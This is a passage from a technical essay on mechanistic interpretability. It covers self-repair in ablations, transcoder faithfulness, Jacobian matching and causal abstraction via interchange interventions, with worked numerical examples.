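where λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 at the midpoint between the two values and −1 at the opposite value. With own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, a unit opposes the verdict by 1.0 in the normal run and supports it by 0.5 at the midpoint. It seems to have come to the rescue, but only because its constant opposition to the neuron had less to oppose. Of 81 later units, 52 behaved like this and 16 reinforced the neuron. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads tested on the name task fitted the line, and all seven were of the opposing kind.

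The evidence doesn't show that this holds in general. If it did, most self-repair would be erasure, which a graph can at least partly represent. Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose output vocabulary concerned truth or falsity, and the main experiment covers a single task. The lines also describe averages over hundreds of prompts. An average could rise smoothly even if a backup switched on at a different point on each prompt, and an attribution graph has to be accurate for each prompt individually.

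The same framework helps to settle whether self-repair is an artefact of unnatural ablations. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint is 2, so setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −2. That is well past its value on the false statement and outside the range where the linear approximation holds. Zero ablation here reverses and exaggerates the neuron's signal instead of removing it, and later units respond to the exaggerated signal. For a sparse feature that is off on the contrasting prompt, zero is a natural value, so this particular distortion doesn't occur.

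Normalization is the clearest artefact, because it would amplify the remaining stream in any model, whatever it had learned. How much it matters depends on the intervention. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This is consistent with the 30% from ordinary text, because they moved a neuron towards its value on a matched prompt, which need not shrink the stream much. The layers that correct each other do so even without ablation, and the straight lines hold within the range of natural activations. The response is real, but calling it "repair" is often misleading.

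### How compensation escapes the graph

Compensation through active features appears in the graph as negative paths, but it can also be hidden inside a single edge. With a per-layer transcoder, the graph might show one feature adding 3 to a logit and a second feature, in the next layer, subtracting 2 in response. A cross-layer feature writes to both layers, so it could learn to write both the 3 and the −2, and the graph would show a single edge of 1. How much of a feature's effect counts as direct therefore depends partly on the dictionary.

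Three other routes leave no trace.

Removing a feature can change the normalization denominators, which the graph treats as constants. In the earlier example with an original logit of 10, the graph would predict that the logit falls by 0.5, but it actually falls by 0.31, and no edge accounts for the difference.

In GPT-2 small, the name movers' output makes the backup heads pay less attention to the name, according to *Copy Suppression*. Suppose a backup head would add 4 to the correct name's logit at an attention weight of 1, but its weight on the name is only 0.1, so it adds 0.4. If removing the name movers raises the weight to 0.6, the head adds 2.4, which restores 2.0 of the lost logit. The graph includes the 0.4 but treats the weight of 0.1 as fixed, so it can't show that the name movers' output lowered that weight.

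This seems to happen in Claude 3.5 Haiku too, according to a note in Kamath and colleagues' study of attention. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment from the previous section, they had to edit 3% to 10% of heads to change the model's answer. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to edit fewer than half as many for the same effect. The attention of the unedited heads must therefore normally shift in a way that counteracts the edit. Kamath and colleagues suspect the Hydra effect, with later heads attending to "Sally" when the edited ones stop, but they leave investigating this further to future work.

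Ameisen and colleagues froze attention patterns when they suppressed features on the acronym prompt, which blocks this kind of compensation. Success in such a test shows that a feature contributes to the answer, but it doesn't show that suppressing the feature would have the same effect if attention patterns could change. Compensation may also be one reason researchers often have to steer features far past zero.

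*Features that were off.* A source can keep another feature off, and as the third section showed, the graph leaves out this effect. If that feature would have supported the same logit, removing the source turns it on and restores part of what the logit lost. Rerunning the local replacement model with all its inactive features included would reveal this response, because the gates are recomputed, but not the other two, because the denominators and attention patterns stay frozen.

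### Contribution or dependence?

If a feature contributes 3 to the logit but removing it would lower the logit by only 1, it is unclear which number measures the feature's causal role. Philosophers have argued about cases like this for decades, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their arguments to neural networks. In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis proposed that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. An ablation tests for this kind of dependence.

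In the standard counterexample, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit together and either would have been enough to break it, the shattering is *overdetermined*. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been, her throw *preempts* his. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw in both cases, so her throw does not count as a cause under the test. This is hard to accept, especially when only her rock touched the glass.

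Lewis later allowed a chain of dependences to count as causation, even if the last event doesn't depend on the first, but this can give odd results. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but it would be odd to say the boulder saved the hiker's life. In an attribution graph, the boulder would have a path of −1 to survival through the danger and a path of +1 through the ducking. The two paths correctly sum to zero, but someone who followed only the second would conclude that the boulder saved the hiker.

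Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl also ask what would happen without the cause, but their definition allows us to hold some other facts as they actually were. In the preemption case, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw caused it to break.

The edge of 3 also measures an effect of removing the feature: the logit falls by 3 if we hold the backup at its normal contribution of 0. So when we read an edge as a contribution, we are still making a counterfactual claim, but about a model whose other parts can't adjust to the removal.

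In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on the name task in GPT-2 small. When they patched each group of heads in the usual way, the backups had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers, which normally do the task, only 0.14. They then averaged over many experiments that patched sets of heads together while holding randomly chosen later heads at their normal values. This gave the name movers a score of 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The exact scores depend on how often each set is drawn, so they aren't a neutral measure of causal strength.

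Holding other facts fixed doesn't help with overdetermination. If Billy's rock also hit the bottle, the bottle still breaks without Suzy's throw when that fact is held fixed, and only removing both throws shows that either mattered. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated such a case in a large language model, where causes usually add up and each has some measurable effect. But the model's answer can be overdetermined even when its logits are not. Suppose the wrong token's logit starts 4 above the right token's, and two features each add 5 to the right token's logit. The right token wins by 6 with both features and by 1 with only one, and loses by 4 with neither. Removing one feature lowers the right token's logit by exactly the 5 that the feature's edge predicts, but the model's answer stays the same.

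*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) disputes this definition, arguing that it draws the line between these two kinds of case in the wrong place.

The case for contributions is that they describe the run we want to explain. After an ablation, the model reaches its answer by a different route, and the measured loss of 1 depends as much on the backup as on the feature. If every component had a perfect backup, ablating any one of them would have no effect, and nothing would seem to cause the output. Mueller adds that if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablations will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

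One argument for measuring dependence is that someone who wants to stop a model from giving a harmful answer needs to know what happens when they remove a feature, and an edge of 3 would lead them to expect too large an effect. Contributions also count output that a later layer cancels. If one layer writes 3 and the next erases 2 of it, as layers in many models seem to do, holding the second layer's −2 fixed while removing the 3 keeps the correction after removing what it corrected. Finally, an edge depends on what the method freezes and how the dictionary divides the computation, whereas the total effect of a given edit depends only on the original model.

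The difference between a feature's attribution and the effect of removing it may not matter much for choosing which components to study. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components are usually far more important than the rest, so they still stand out when repair is partial. The difference matters when someone uses the attribution value itself. In that case, I think an edge should count as evidence of what a feature contributed, and a claim that the feature was necessary should rest on an ablation with nothing frozen.

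Researchers can also find where the compensation comes from by removing the feature with every later component frozen, then releasing the components one kind at a time. If the loss is 3.0 with everything frozen, 2.7 once the denominators can change, 1.5 once attention can also shift, and 1.0 once the MLPs can also respond, then attention accounts for 1.2 of the 2.0 restored. Releasing the components in a different order could divide the 2.0 differently, because joint effects have no unique division of credit.

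## Does the replacement model compute the answer the way the original does?

An attribution graph could be wrong about how the model works even if no later component compensated for a removed feature, because transcoder features may produce the same MLP outputs as the original neurons through a different computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining (2026)* compares the replacement model to a model organism, which biologists study in place of the organism they want to understand. Findings about the substitute apply to the original only if the two work alike.

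Ameisen and colleagues call the required property mechanistic faithfulness. They measure it by how closely the replacement model's responses to perturbations match the original's.

### Same activations, different mechanisms

A transcoder can match an MLP perfectly on its training data but compute a different function. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every training text. If the MLP outputs x₁ and the transcoder outputs x₂, the error is zero throughout training. On a new text where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the MLP outputs 1 and the transcoder outputs 0. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented unless a source is named.)

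Two systems can also give the same output for every input but take different steps, like the two multiplication programs in the third section. Testing more inputs can't reveal this difference because the outputs always match. Finding it requires inspecting or changing the intermediate steps.

Training a transcoder to match every MLP's output, rather than just the model's final answer, rules out many other ways of computing that answer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting a list. Many algorithms can do it, but two programs whose memory matches after every step are probably running the same one. A per-layer transcoder must match each MLP in one nonlinear step, so it has little room for a different sequence of steps, though it can still learn the wrong function within that step.

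A cross-layer transcoder must also match every MLP's output, but it can use features from any earlier layer to do so. It can therefore predict the layer 10 MLP's output using features from layer 1, without representing what happens in between.

### A feature that memorizes one input

Olah's toy model shows how a single-layer transcoder can learn the wrong function. The original network computes the absolute value of each input entry with two ReLU units:

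|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

Each entry of the input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained to imitate this network, with a penalty on active features, learned almost exactly these units.

Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical copies of one point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature that turns on for p and writes p to the output:

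p · ReLU(λ p·x − b).

With λ = 1 and b = 2, this feature's activation at p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it produces the correct output (1, 1, 1) in the first three entries. The ordinary solution needs three active features for this input, so the shortcut uses two fewer on 5% of the data, an average reduction of 0.1 active features per input. This calculation fits Olah's finding that such features form when the product of the repetition rate and the sparsity penalty is high enough. The ordinary features for the three entries also rotated slightly, which kept them off at p.

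The original network processes p like any other input, so a feature that memorizes p reflects the transcoder's training data and not the network's mechanism. The feature would be correct if the network had memorized p too.

An attribution graph for p would not reveal that the replacement model computes the answer differently. The reconstruction is exact, so the error node is zero. The memorizing feature would receive an edge of 1 from each of x₁, x₂ and x₃, and an edge of −2 from its bias. Its edge to the first output would be 1, so the graph would credit all three inputs equally for that output, although in the original model it depends only on x₁.

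### Checking derivatives as well as outputs

The mistake is visible in the layer's Jacobian. At p, the original's Jacobian for the first three entries has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorizing feature's Jacobian has ones in all nine positions. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the original outputs (0.9, 1, 1) but the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

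Olah prefers to compare Jacobians rather than weights because many sets of weights describe the same layer, as with the rescaled features in the third section. The layer's Jacobian is the sum, over active neurons, of output weights times input weights, so rescaling doesn't change it.

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²_F.

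Computing this directly would be very expensive. With 4,096 dimensions in the residual stream, each Jacobian has about 17 million entries for every token. Olah instead multiplies both matrices by a random vector v and penalizes the squared length of the difference, because

‖D‖²_F = K · E‖Dv‖²,

where D is the difference between the Jacobians, E is the average over random vectors, and K is a constant that depends on their scale. Backpropagation can compute these products without building either matrix.

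In the toy example, D has six entries of size 1, so its squared norm is 6. Suppose each entry of v is 1 or −1 at random, which makes K equal to 1. If all three signs agree, ‖Dv‖² is 12, and otherwise it is 4. The signs agree in two of the eight cases, so the average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4)/8 = 6, as required.

Jacobian matching removed the memorizing feature, although some of the remaining features were still slightly rotated. The transcoder can also match the Jacobian by learning spurious features with large weights and very negative biases. For instance, ReLU(100x − 99.99) has a slope of 100 at x = 1 but an activation of only 0.01, so it can correct the Jacobian while barely increasing a penalty proportional to activation. Olah reduced this problem with a penalty that comes closer to counting active features.

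Matching a real model's Jacobian exactly may not be desirable. If a model in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons, those neurons also help to represent other concepts. When the feature is active, the Jacobian should have one strong direction for that feature and about nine weak ones for the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched all ten directions would copy side effects of superposition, so Olah recommends making the match closer but not exact.

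Olah presents all of this with low confidence and asks readers to treat it like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still describes Jacobian matching as a proposed solution.

### How well do real transcoders match?

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of real MLPs and their transcoders. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model, the similarity was about 0.3. The features that closely match a single neuron also reached about 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05.

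Superposition makes 1.0 the wrong target, so 0.3 is hard to judge by itself. A better comparison is the original MLP with only its most active neurons kept. Across the late layers, this reduced MLP's Jacobian matched the full MLP's at least as well as the transcoder's did. The transcoder's extra features therefore add little to the description of how the layer responds to small changes, even though some of them represent concepts that no single neuron does.

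Those extra features also vary between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. In transcoders with about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and these accounted for 13.7% of the activations. This suggests that most individual features fail the fourth section's test of stability across dictionary seeds. But they counted only close matches, so two runs could still agree on groups of features.

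*Sparse Transformer (2026)* reports a more favourable result. It trained models whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors. The average cosine similarity between the learned and true vectors was 52.6% higher for a transcoder than for a sparse autoencoder. But the original MLP in this test is already sparse, so the sparsity penalty favours the correct solution, an advantage the transcoder would not have with an ordinary MLP.

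### A circuit that loses a step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can skip a step that the original model takes. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons,

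e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

and the second has one,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If only one of the two pairs differs, the four neurons sum to 1 and i is 0. Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so the second layer isn't repeating or amplifying what the first layer wrote.

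Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly with about two active features per input. Only eight features were active on any input, and they worked as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four detected cases where one of the pairs was equal. All eight were in the first layer, although the original model's answer depends on a second-layer neuron.

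A per-layer transcoder (PLT) also reconstructed everything perfectly, but it kept the second step. Its second-layer features took only e, f, g and h as input, and turned on only when the expression was true.

The two explanations predict different results for an intervention. If we stop the second layer from reading e in the example above, the original's i drops from 1 to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The CLT has no feature in the second layer that reads e, so it predicts that i will stay at 1. The CLT therefore maps inputs to the correct answers but mispredicts what happens when we break the connection between the layers.

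The CLT's sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut. For a feature with activation a, Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty proportional to

tanh(c · ‖w‖ · a),

where ‖w‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2. With c and a both equal to 1, the penalty is tanh(2) = 0.96. Four separate features that each write to one layer would cost 4 × tanh(1) = 3.05. A TopK dictionary limits only the number of active features, so writing to extra layers costs it nothing.

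This toy problem makes memorization unusually easy. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the original design would need 21 neurons, but a table would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 features for the true cases alone. Large dictionaries, however, have millions of features, enough for many small tables.

### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows the true circuit in a language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for signs that CLTs move computation into early layers. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. They also compared public transcoders for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. Nearly all the positive contributions in the CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while those in the PLT graphs were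 spread fairly evenly over all layers.

Zhuo and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in a newer CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base. The CLT averaged 13.8 active features per token in layer 3, although the early layers are easy to reconstruct, and only 0.9 in the last layer. But the highest average, 14.4, was in a middle layer that is hard to reconstruct. So the amount of computation that moves forward probably depends on the model and the training method.

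Shabalin and Piotrowski found another possible sign, in two open CLTs, that the replacement model computes differently from the original. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled its closest neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They call this result preliminary. But a feature that correctly combines the work of several layers might also not resemble any single neuron.

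The two kinds of graph disagree most clearly on the MIT License, a standard software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, features for forms of "sell" combine with more general features for lists of present-tense verbs to produce the answer. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its features for "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model simply recites the licence.

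Lange and colleagues tested the verb-list features on 20 other prompts containing verb lists and on 20 controls. The features turned on for 11 of the lists and none of the controls. Multiplying their activations by −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and similar steering worked on an invented licence. These results show that the features respond to verb lists outside the original licence and can influence verb forms, but they don't prove that the model normally relies on them for this prediction. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT's explanation might be the correct one.

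### Are shorter graphs worth the risk?

The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" from the third section raises the same problem. Its PLT graph contains a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that is missing from its CLT graph. If the original model contains this chain, the CLT is unfaithful, but we can't tell from the PLT graph alone whether the model contains it.

Ameisen and colleagues still prefer CLTs because shorter paths (an average of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 on the capital-city prompt) are easier to read. With a PLT graph, a person has to recognize and merge the features that repeat one concept at each layer. Longer chains are also more likely to have a missing feature. If a dictionary has a 10% chance of missing each feature, it captures all of a seven-feature chain only 48% of the time.

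A graph that omits intermediate steps can still support correct coarse claims. In the Boolean example, the CLT correctly shows that the answer depends on all four inputs. In the Copenhagen example, both graphs trace the answer back to the city's name. Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests also supported their circuits mostly at a coarse level and did not clearly favour either kind of transcoder.

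The licence example limits this defence, because the two graphs suggest different answers even to the coarse question of whether the model only recites the text or also uses general grammar. The difference matters because a model that only recites may fail when the wording changes. A CLT graph is therefore better evidence of where information came from than of how many steps the model took or whether it used a particular intermediate concept. When a conclusion depends on an intermediate step, researchers should compare the graph with one from PLTs and then block that step in the original model.

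### Proposals for more faithful replacements

Lange and colleagues suggest several changes to CLTs, none of which they have tested systematically. One is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of concatenating the vectors and taking the length of the result. In the four-layer example, this raises the total length from 2 to 4. But if the sum stays inside the tanh, the penalty for the single feature is still at most 1, compared with a total of 3.05 for four separate features. That may be why the distribution of active features across layers changed little in an informal trial on Qwen 3.

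Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to nearby layers, such as the next five. A feature in the first layer could no longer write directly to the last, although features could still skip steps within their range. In an 80-layer model, this would also cut the number of layer-to-layer decoders from about 3,200 to 400.

A different strategy is to replace less of the model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing (2026)* studies how fine-tuning changed a model. It keeps each MLP from the version before fine-tuning and trains a transcoder T only on the difference:

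MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_target(x).

The base MLP still computes its own response to interventions, so a mistake in T affects only the part that fine-tuning changed. This approach does not explain the base MLP's computation, so it suits questions about what fine-tuning added.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the model's own neurons rather than transcoders. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". When they left about 200 neurons intact and set the other MLP neurons to their average activations, the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb. They also reproduced the reasoning chain from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and changed the model's answer by steering small groups of neurons.

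Using neurons removes the risk that a trained dictionary introduces a mechanism the original model doesn't have. It also leaves no reconstruction error, so no error nodes are needed. But Arora and colleagues still freeze attention weights and normalization denominators to calculate attributions, so those sources of error remain. Their ablation test can also miss neurons that matter. If one neuron outside the circuit adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, even though each neuron affects it.

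Shabalin and Piotrowski keep only the most active neurons in each layer and use a small amount of training to learn a linear map that corrects the resulting MLP output. The corrected neurons reproduced the original model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions.

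They also tried starting a transcoder's encoder vectors along the directions of real neurons instead of at random. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoder vectors at least moderately resembled a neuron's from 11% to 92%, with little loss in reconstruction. That makes the dictionary easier to relate to the original MLP, but they tested faithfulness only by comparing derivatives, so whether such a dictionary also predicts the effects of large interventions is still an open question.

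## What does causal abstraction demand of an attribution graph?

Causal abstraction is a relation between a simple causal model and a detailed one. It holds when corresponding interventions on the two models always produce matching results. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) proposes this relation as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, with a neural network as the detailed model and a researcher's explanation of that network as the simple one.

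Causal abstraction rests on an interventionist view of causes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) defines X, on this view, as a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while every other variable stays fixed. The paper distinguishes attribution, which scores parts of the input by importance, from causal intervention, and argues that understanding how a network processes information requires intervening on it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats its attribution graphs as hypotheses about Claude 3.5 Haiku that need support from interventions, and causal abstraction makes such hypotheses precise enough to test.

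### Causal models and alignments

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are activations and whose mechanisms come from its weights. A hard intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant, as when a researcher sets a neuron to zero.

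To compare a simple model H with a network L, a researcher needs an alignment between them. The alignment assigns each variable of H a group of activations in L. The groups can't overlap, and the comparison ignores any activation outside them. The alignment also translates activation patterns into values of the high-level variable. For example, a group of two neurons might represent Texas with the pattern (5, 0) and California with (0, 4), while (5, 4) has no translation. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented unless a source is named.)

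Let τ be the translation from states of the network to states of the simple model, and let ω(i) be the high-level counterpart of an intervention i on the network. H is an abstraction of L if, for every i that has a counterpart,

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i).

Causal abstraction requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result into the simple model's terms gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the simple model.

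### Interchange interventions

Most activation patterns have no obvious translation. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using only patterns that the network itself produces.

1. Run the network on a source input and record the activations aligned with one high-level variable.
2. Run the network on a base input with those activations fixed at their recorded values, and let everything later respond.
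3. Make the same swap in the high-level model.
4. Compare the two outputs.

The researcher then has to choose only the groups and a translation for the inputs. The pattern a group has on an input gets the value that the high-level variable has on that input. The abstraction fails if two inputs produce the same pattern but should have different high-level values. For example, a group with the pattern (5, 0) on prompts about both Dallas and Oakland can't represent the state.

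Geiger and colleagues use "activation patching" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. Causal abstraction also requires the third step, in which an explicit model predicts what each patch should do.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these predictions that are correct:

IIA = E[ 1{output of L after i = output of H after ω(i)} ].

The term in braces equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and E averages over a chosen distribution of interventions.

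Geiger and colleagues illustrate the standard with a task about two pairs of shapes. The correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model checks each pair and then checks whether the two results agree. With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Combining a base input with one source input gives 81² = 6,561 combinations, and using a separate source for each intermediate result gives 81³ = 531,441. Geiger and colleagues hand-built a small network that agrees with the high-level model in every case.

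### Concepts spread over several neurons

When the same network learns the task by training, we can't tell from its weights whether it follows this algorithm. One obstacle to testing this is that many neurons are polysemantic, so swapping one neuron's value swaps several concepts at once. A *distributed* interchange intervention first changes the coordinates, then swaps the value of one new coordinate and changes back to the original coordinates.

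Suppose two neurons represent the state along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another concept along (−0.8, 0.6). The base input gives activations of (1, 2), whose coordinates along these directions are 2.2 and 0.4. The source input gives activations of (3, −1), with coordinates 1.0 and −3.0. Replacing only the base's state coordinate with the source's gives coordinates 1.0 and 0.4, which correspond to activations of (0.28, 1.04). Both neurons' activations have changed, but the other concept's coordinate is still 0.4.

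Distributed alignment search learns a rotation by training it so that swaps in the network have the same effect as swaps in the high-level model. For the trained network in the shapes task, it found a rotation under which the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

A rotation loses no information, because it has as many coordinates as the original vector, but a feature dictionary has more features than dimensions and leaves a reconstruction error. Geiger and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder would be a lossless change of coordinates only if it reconstructed activations perfectly, which never happens in practice. The extra features also mean that different feature values can give the same vector. In the first section's example of three concepts 120 degrees apart in a plane, turning all three on at equal strength gives the same vector as turning them all off. Transcoders have both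 problems, so in practice a causal model over their features is at best an approximate abstraction.

Causal abstraction can be approximate. To measure how close the approximation is, a researcher chooses a measure of similarity between the two models' states, a distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the special case in which similarity means an exact match between outputs and the statistic is the average.

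### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests an explanation by making changes that should make no difference if the explanation is correct. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the researcher again matches parts of the network with variables of a high-level model, then replaces activations throughout the network. Along the connections that the explanation includes, the new activations come from a random input that gives the relevant high-level variable the same value. Along all other connections, they come from any random input. The score is the share of its performance that the network retains.

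On a prompt about Dallas, scrubbing could replace the activations for Texas with those from a prompt about Houston, and the answer should still be Austin. It would not use a prompt about Oakland, because the state would differ. A good score therefore shows that the parts in the explanation are enough to preserve the answer. Because scrubbing never intervenes on the high-level model, the score doesn't show that changing the state would change the answer correctly.

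### The local replacement model as a causal model

The most literal way to turn an attribution graph into a testable claim is to treat the local replacement model as the high-level model. Its variables are the embeddings, features, error nodes and logits, and its mechanisms are weighted sums followed by gates. A researcher uses a feature's encoder vector to read its activation in the original model, and the feature's decoder vectors to change that activation.

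The local replacement model makes a numerical prediction for any setting of its features, including activations that no text produces. Swapping in another state requires features that were off on the prompt and so have no nodes in the prompt's graph. The dictionary and the frozen attention patterns still determine those features' outgoing weights, so the model can predict the effect of the swap even though the pruned graph can't.

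The model does not predict the effects of interventions on attention patterns, normalization denominators or individual neurons, because none of these is a variable in it. Error nodes are variables, but their mechanisms are constants. If an error node is 0.3 on the prompt and the true error becomes −0.1 after an intervention, the local replacement model still uses 0.3.

The local replacement model matches the original model's output on the prompt it was built for. But Geiger and colleagues point out that IIA reduces to ordinary input–output accuracy when the base and the source are always the same single input. Every local replacement model scores 100% on that test, because its error nodes make its output match the original model's.

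Ameisen and colleagues came closer to a real test when they perturbed both models in the same way, as the fifth section described. Approximate abstraction requires a similarity measure, a set of perturbations and an average, and they had all three. Their average cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after the perturbation can be read as an approximate abstraction score. But they added vectors they chose themselves instead of values from other inputs. They also kept attention frozen in both models, so the score describes an original model whose attention can't respond to the perturbations.

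### The grouped graph as a causal model

When people group a graph's features into supernodes, the result suggests a much smaller causal model whose variables are concepts. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment breaks down into three operations, each similar to a step in simplifying a graph.

*Marginalization* removes a variable and connects its causes directly to its effects. Pruning also removes nodes, but it discards the influence that passed through them. Suppose a source with activation 2 has a weight of 1.5 to an intermediate feature, which has a weight of 1 to the target. Marginalizing the intermediate feature leaves a direct weight of 1.5 from the source to the target, while pruning it leaves no connection and removes 3.0 from the target's input.

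*Variable merge* combines several variables into one, as a supernode does. The merged variable's value is the full list of its members' activations, such as (5, 2, 0), not their sum.

*Value merge* gives several of these lists the same name. If a group has activations (5, 2, 0) on the Dallas prompt and (1, 4, 3) on a Houston prompt, calling both "Texas" implies that swapping one for the other should not change the answer.

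The two causal models cover different interventions on the Dallas prompt:

| Intervention | Local replacement model | City → state → capital |
|---|---|---|
| Put the state from an Oakland prompt in place of Texas | Predicts every later feature and logit, with attention frozen | Predicts Sacramento |
| Replace the word "Dallas" with "Houston" | Predicts logits, but with attention and errors from the Dallas run | Predicts Austin |
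| Halve the Texas features | Predicts every later feature and logit | Undefined |
| Multiply the Texas features by −2 | Predicts every later feature and logit | Undefined |
| Change where an attention head looks | Undefined | Undefined |

Setting the Texas features to zero also has no counterpart in the concept model unless the researcher adds a "no state" value and specifies what follows from it. Ablations can show that the features matter, but they don't test whether the features represent a state.

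A variable has to be able to take more than one value, so a group labelled "Texas" isn't yet a variable. The Dallas graph connects the Texas group to features for saying "Austin" and contains no information about California. Turning this into a model of states and capitals requires adding the other states from one's own knowledge of geography, so the hypothesis goes beyond the graph.

### Swapping Texas for California

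Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for the word "capital", promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes two steps, although a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside them.

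The high-level model for this prompt has three variables and two mechanisms:

state = S(city),  capital = C(state).

If the base prompt is about Dallas and the source prompt is about Oakland, swapping the state gives C(S(Oakland)) = C(California) = Sacramento. If the network instead retrieved "Austin" directly from "Dallas", the swap would not change its answer.

Calculating IIA takes many such swaps. The table gives invented results for four prompts. Each row is a base prompt, each column is the prompt the state comes from, and a cross marks an answer that differs from the high-level model's.

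| Base prompt | Dallas (Texas) | Oakland (California) | Miami (Florida) | Chicago (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Austin | Sacramento | Tallahassee | Springfield |
| Oakland | Austin | Sacramento | Tallahassee | Sacramento ✗ |
| Miami | Austin | Sacramento | Tallahassee | Tallahassee ✗ |
| Chicago | Austin | Springfield ✗ | Tallahassee | Springfield |

The network gives the predicted answer in 13 of 16 cases, so IIA is 81%. Four of the 16 cases are on the diagonal, where the base and source are the same and nothing changes. Without them, IIA is 9 out of 12, or 75%. The failures in the last column happen because the network's representation of Illinois doesn't transfer to every prompt. They aren't due to missing knowledge, since the network can correctly name Springfield as the capital of Illinois.

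A single score does not show this pattern. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore looks for sets of inputs on which an abstraction is fully faithful. It calls two inputs interchange-consistent if every swap between them succeeds. In the table, Dallas, Oakland and Miami form such a set, with an IIA of 100%. Chicago is consistent only with Dallas.

IIA can also miss the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. If the swapped state adds 5 to the logit for "Sacramento" and the shortcut adds 2 to the logit for "Austin", the answer is Sacramento and the swap counts as a success, even though the high-level model leaves out the shortcut. If the shortcut added 6, the swap would fail. Comparing probabilities instead of top answers would make a weak shortcut easier to detect.

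### How the published swaps differ from interchange interventions

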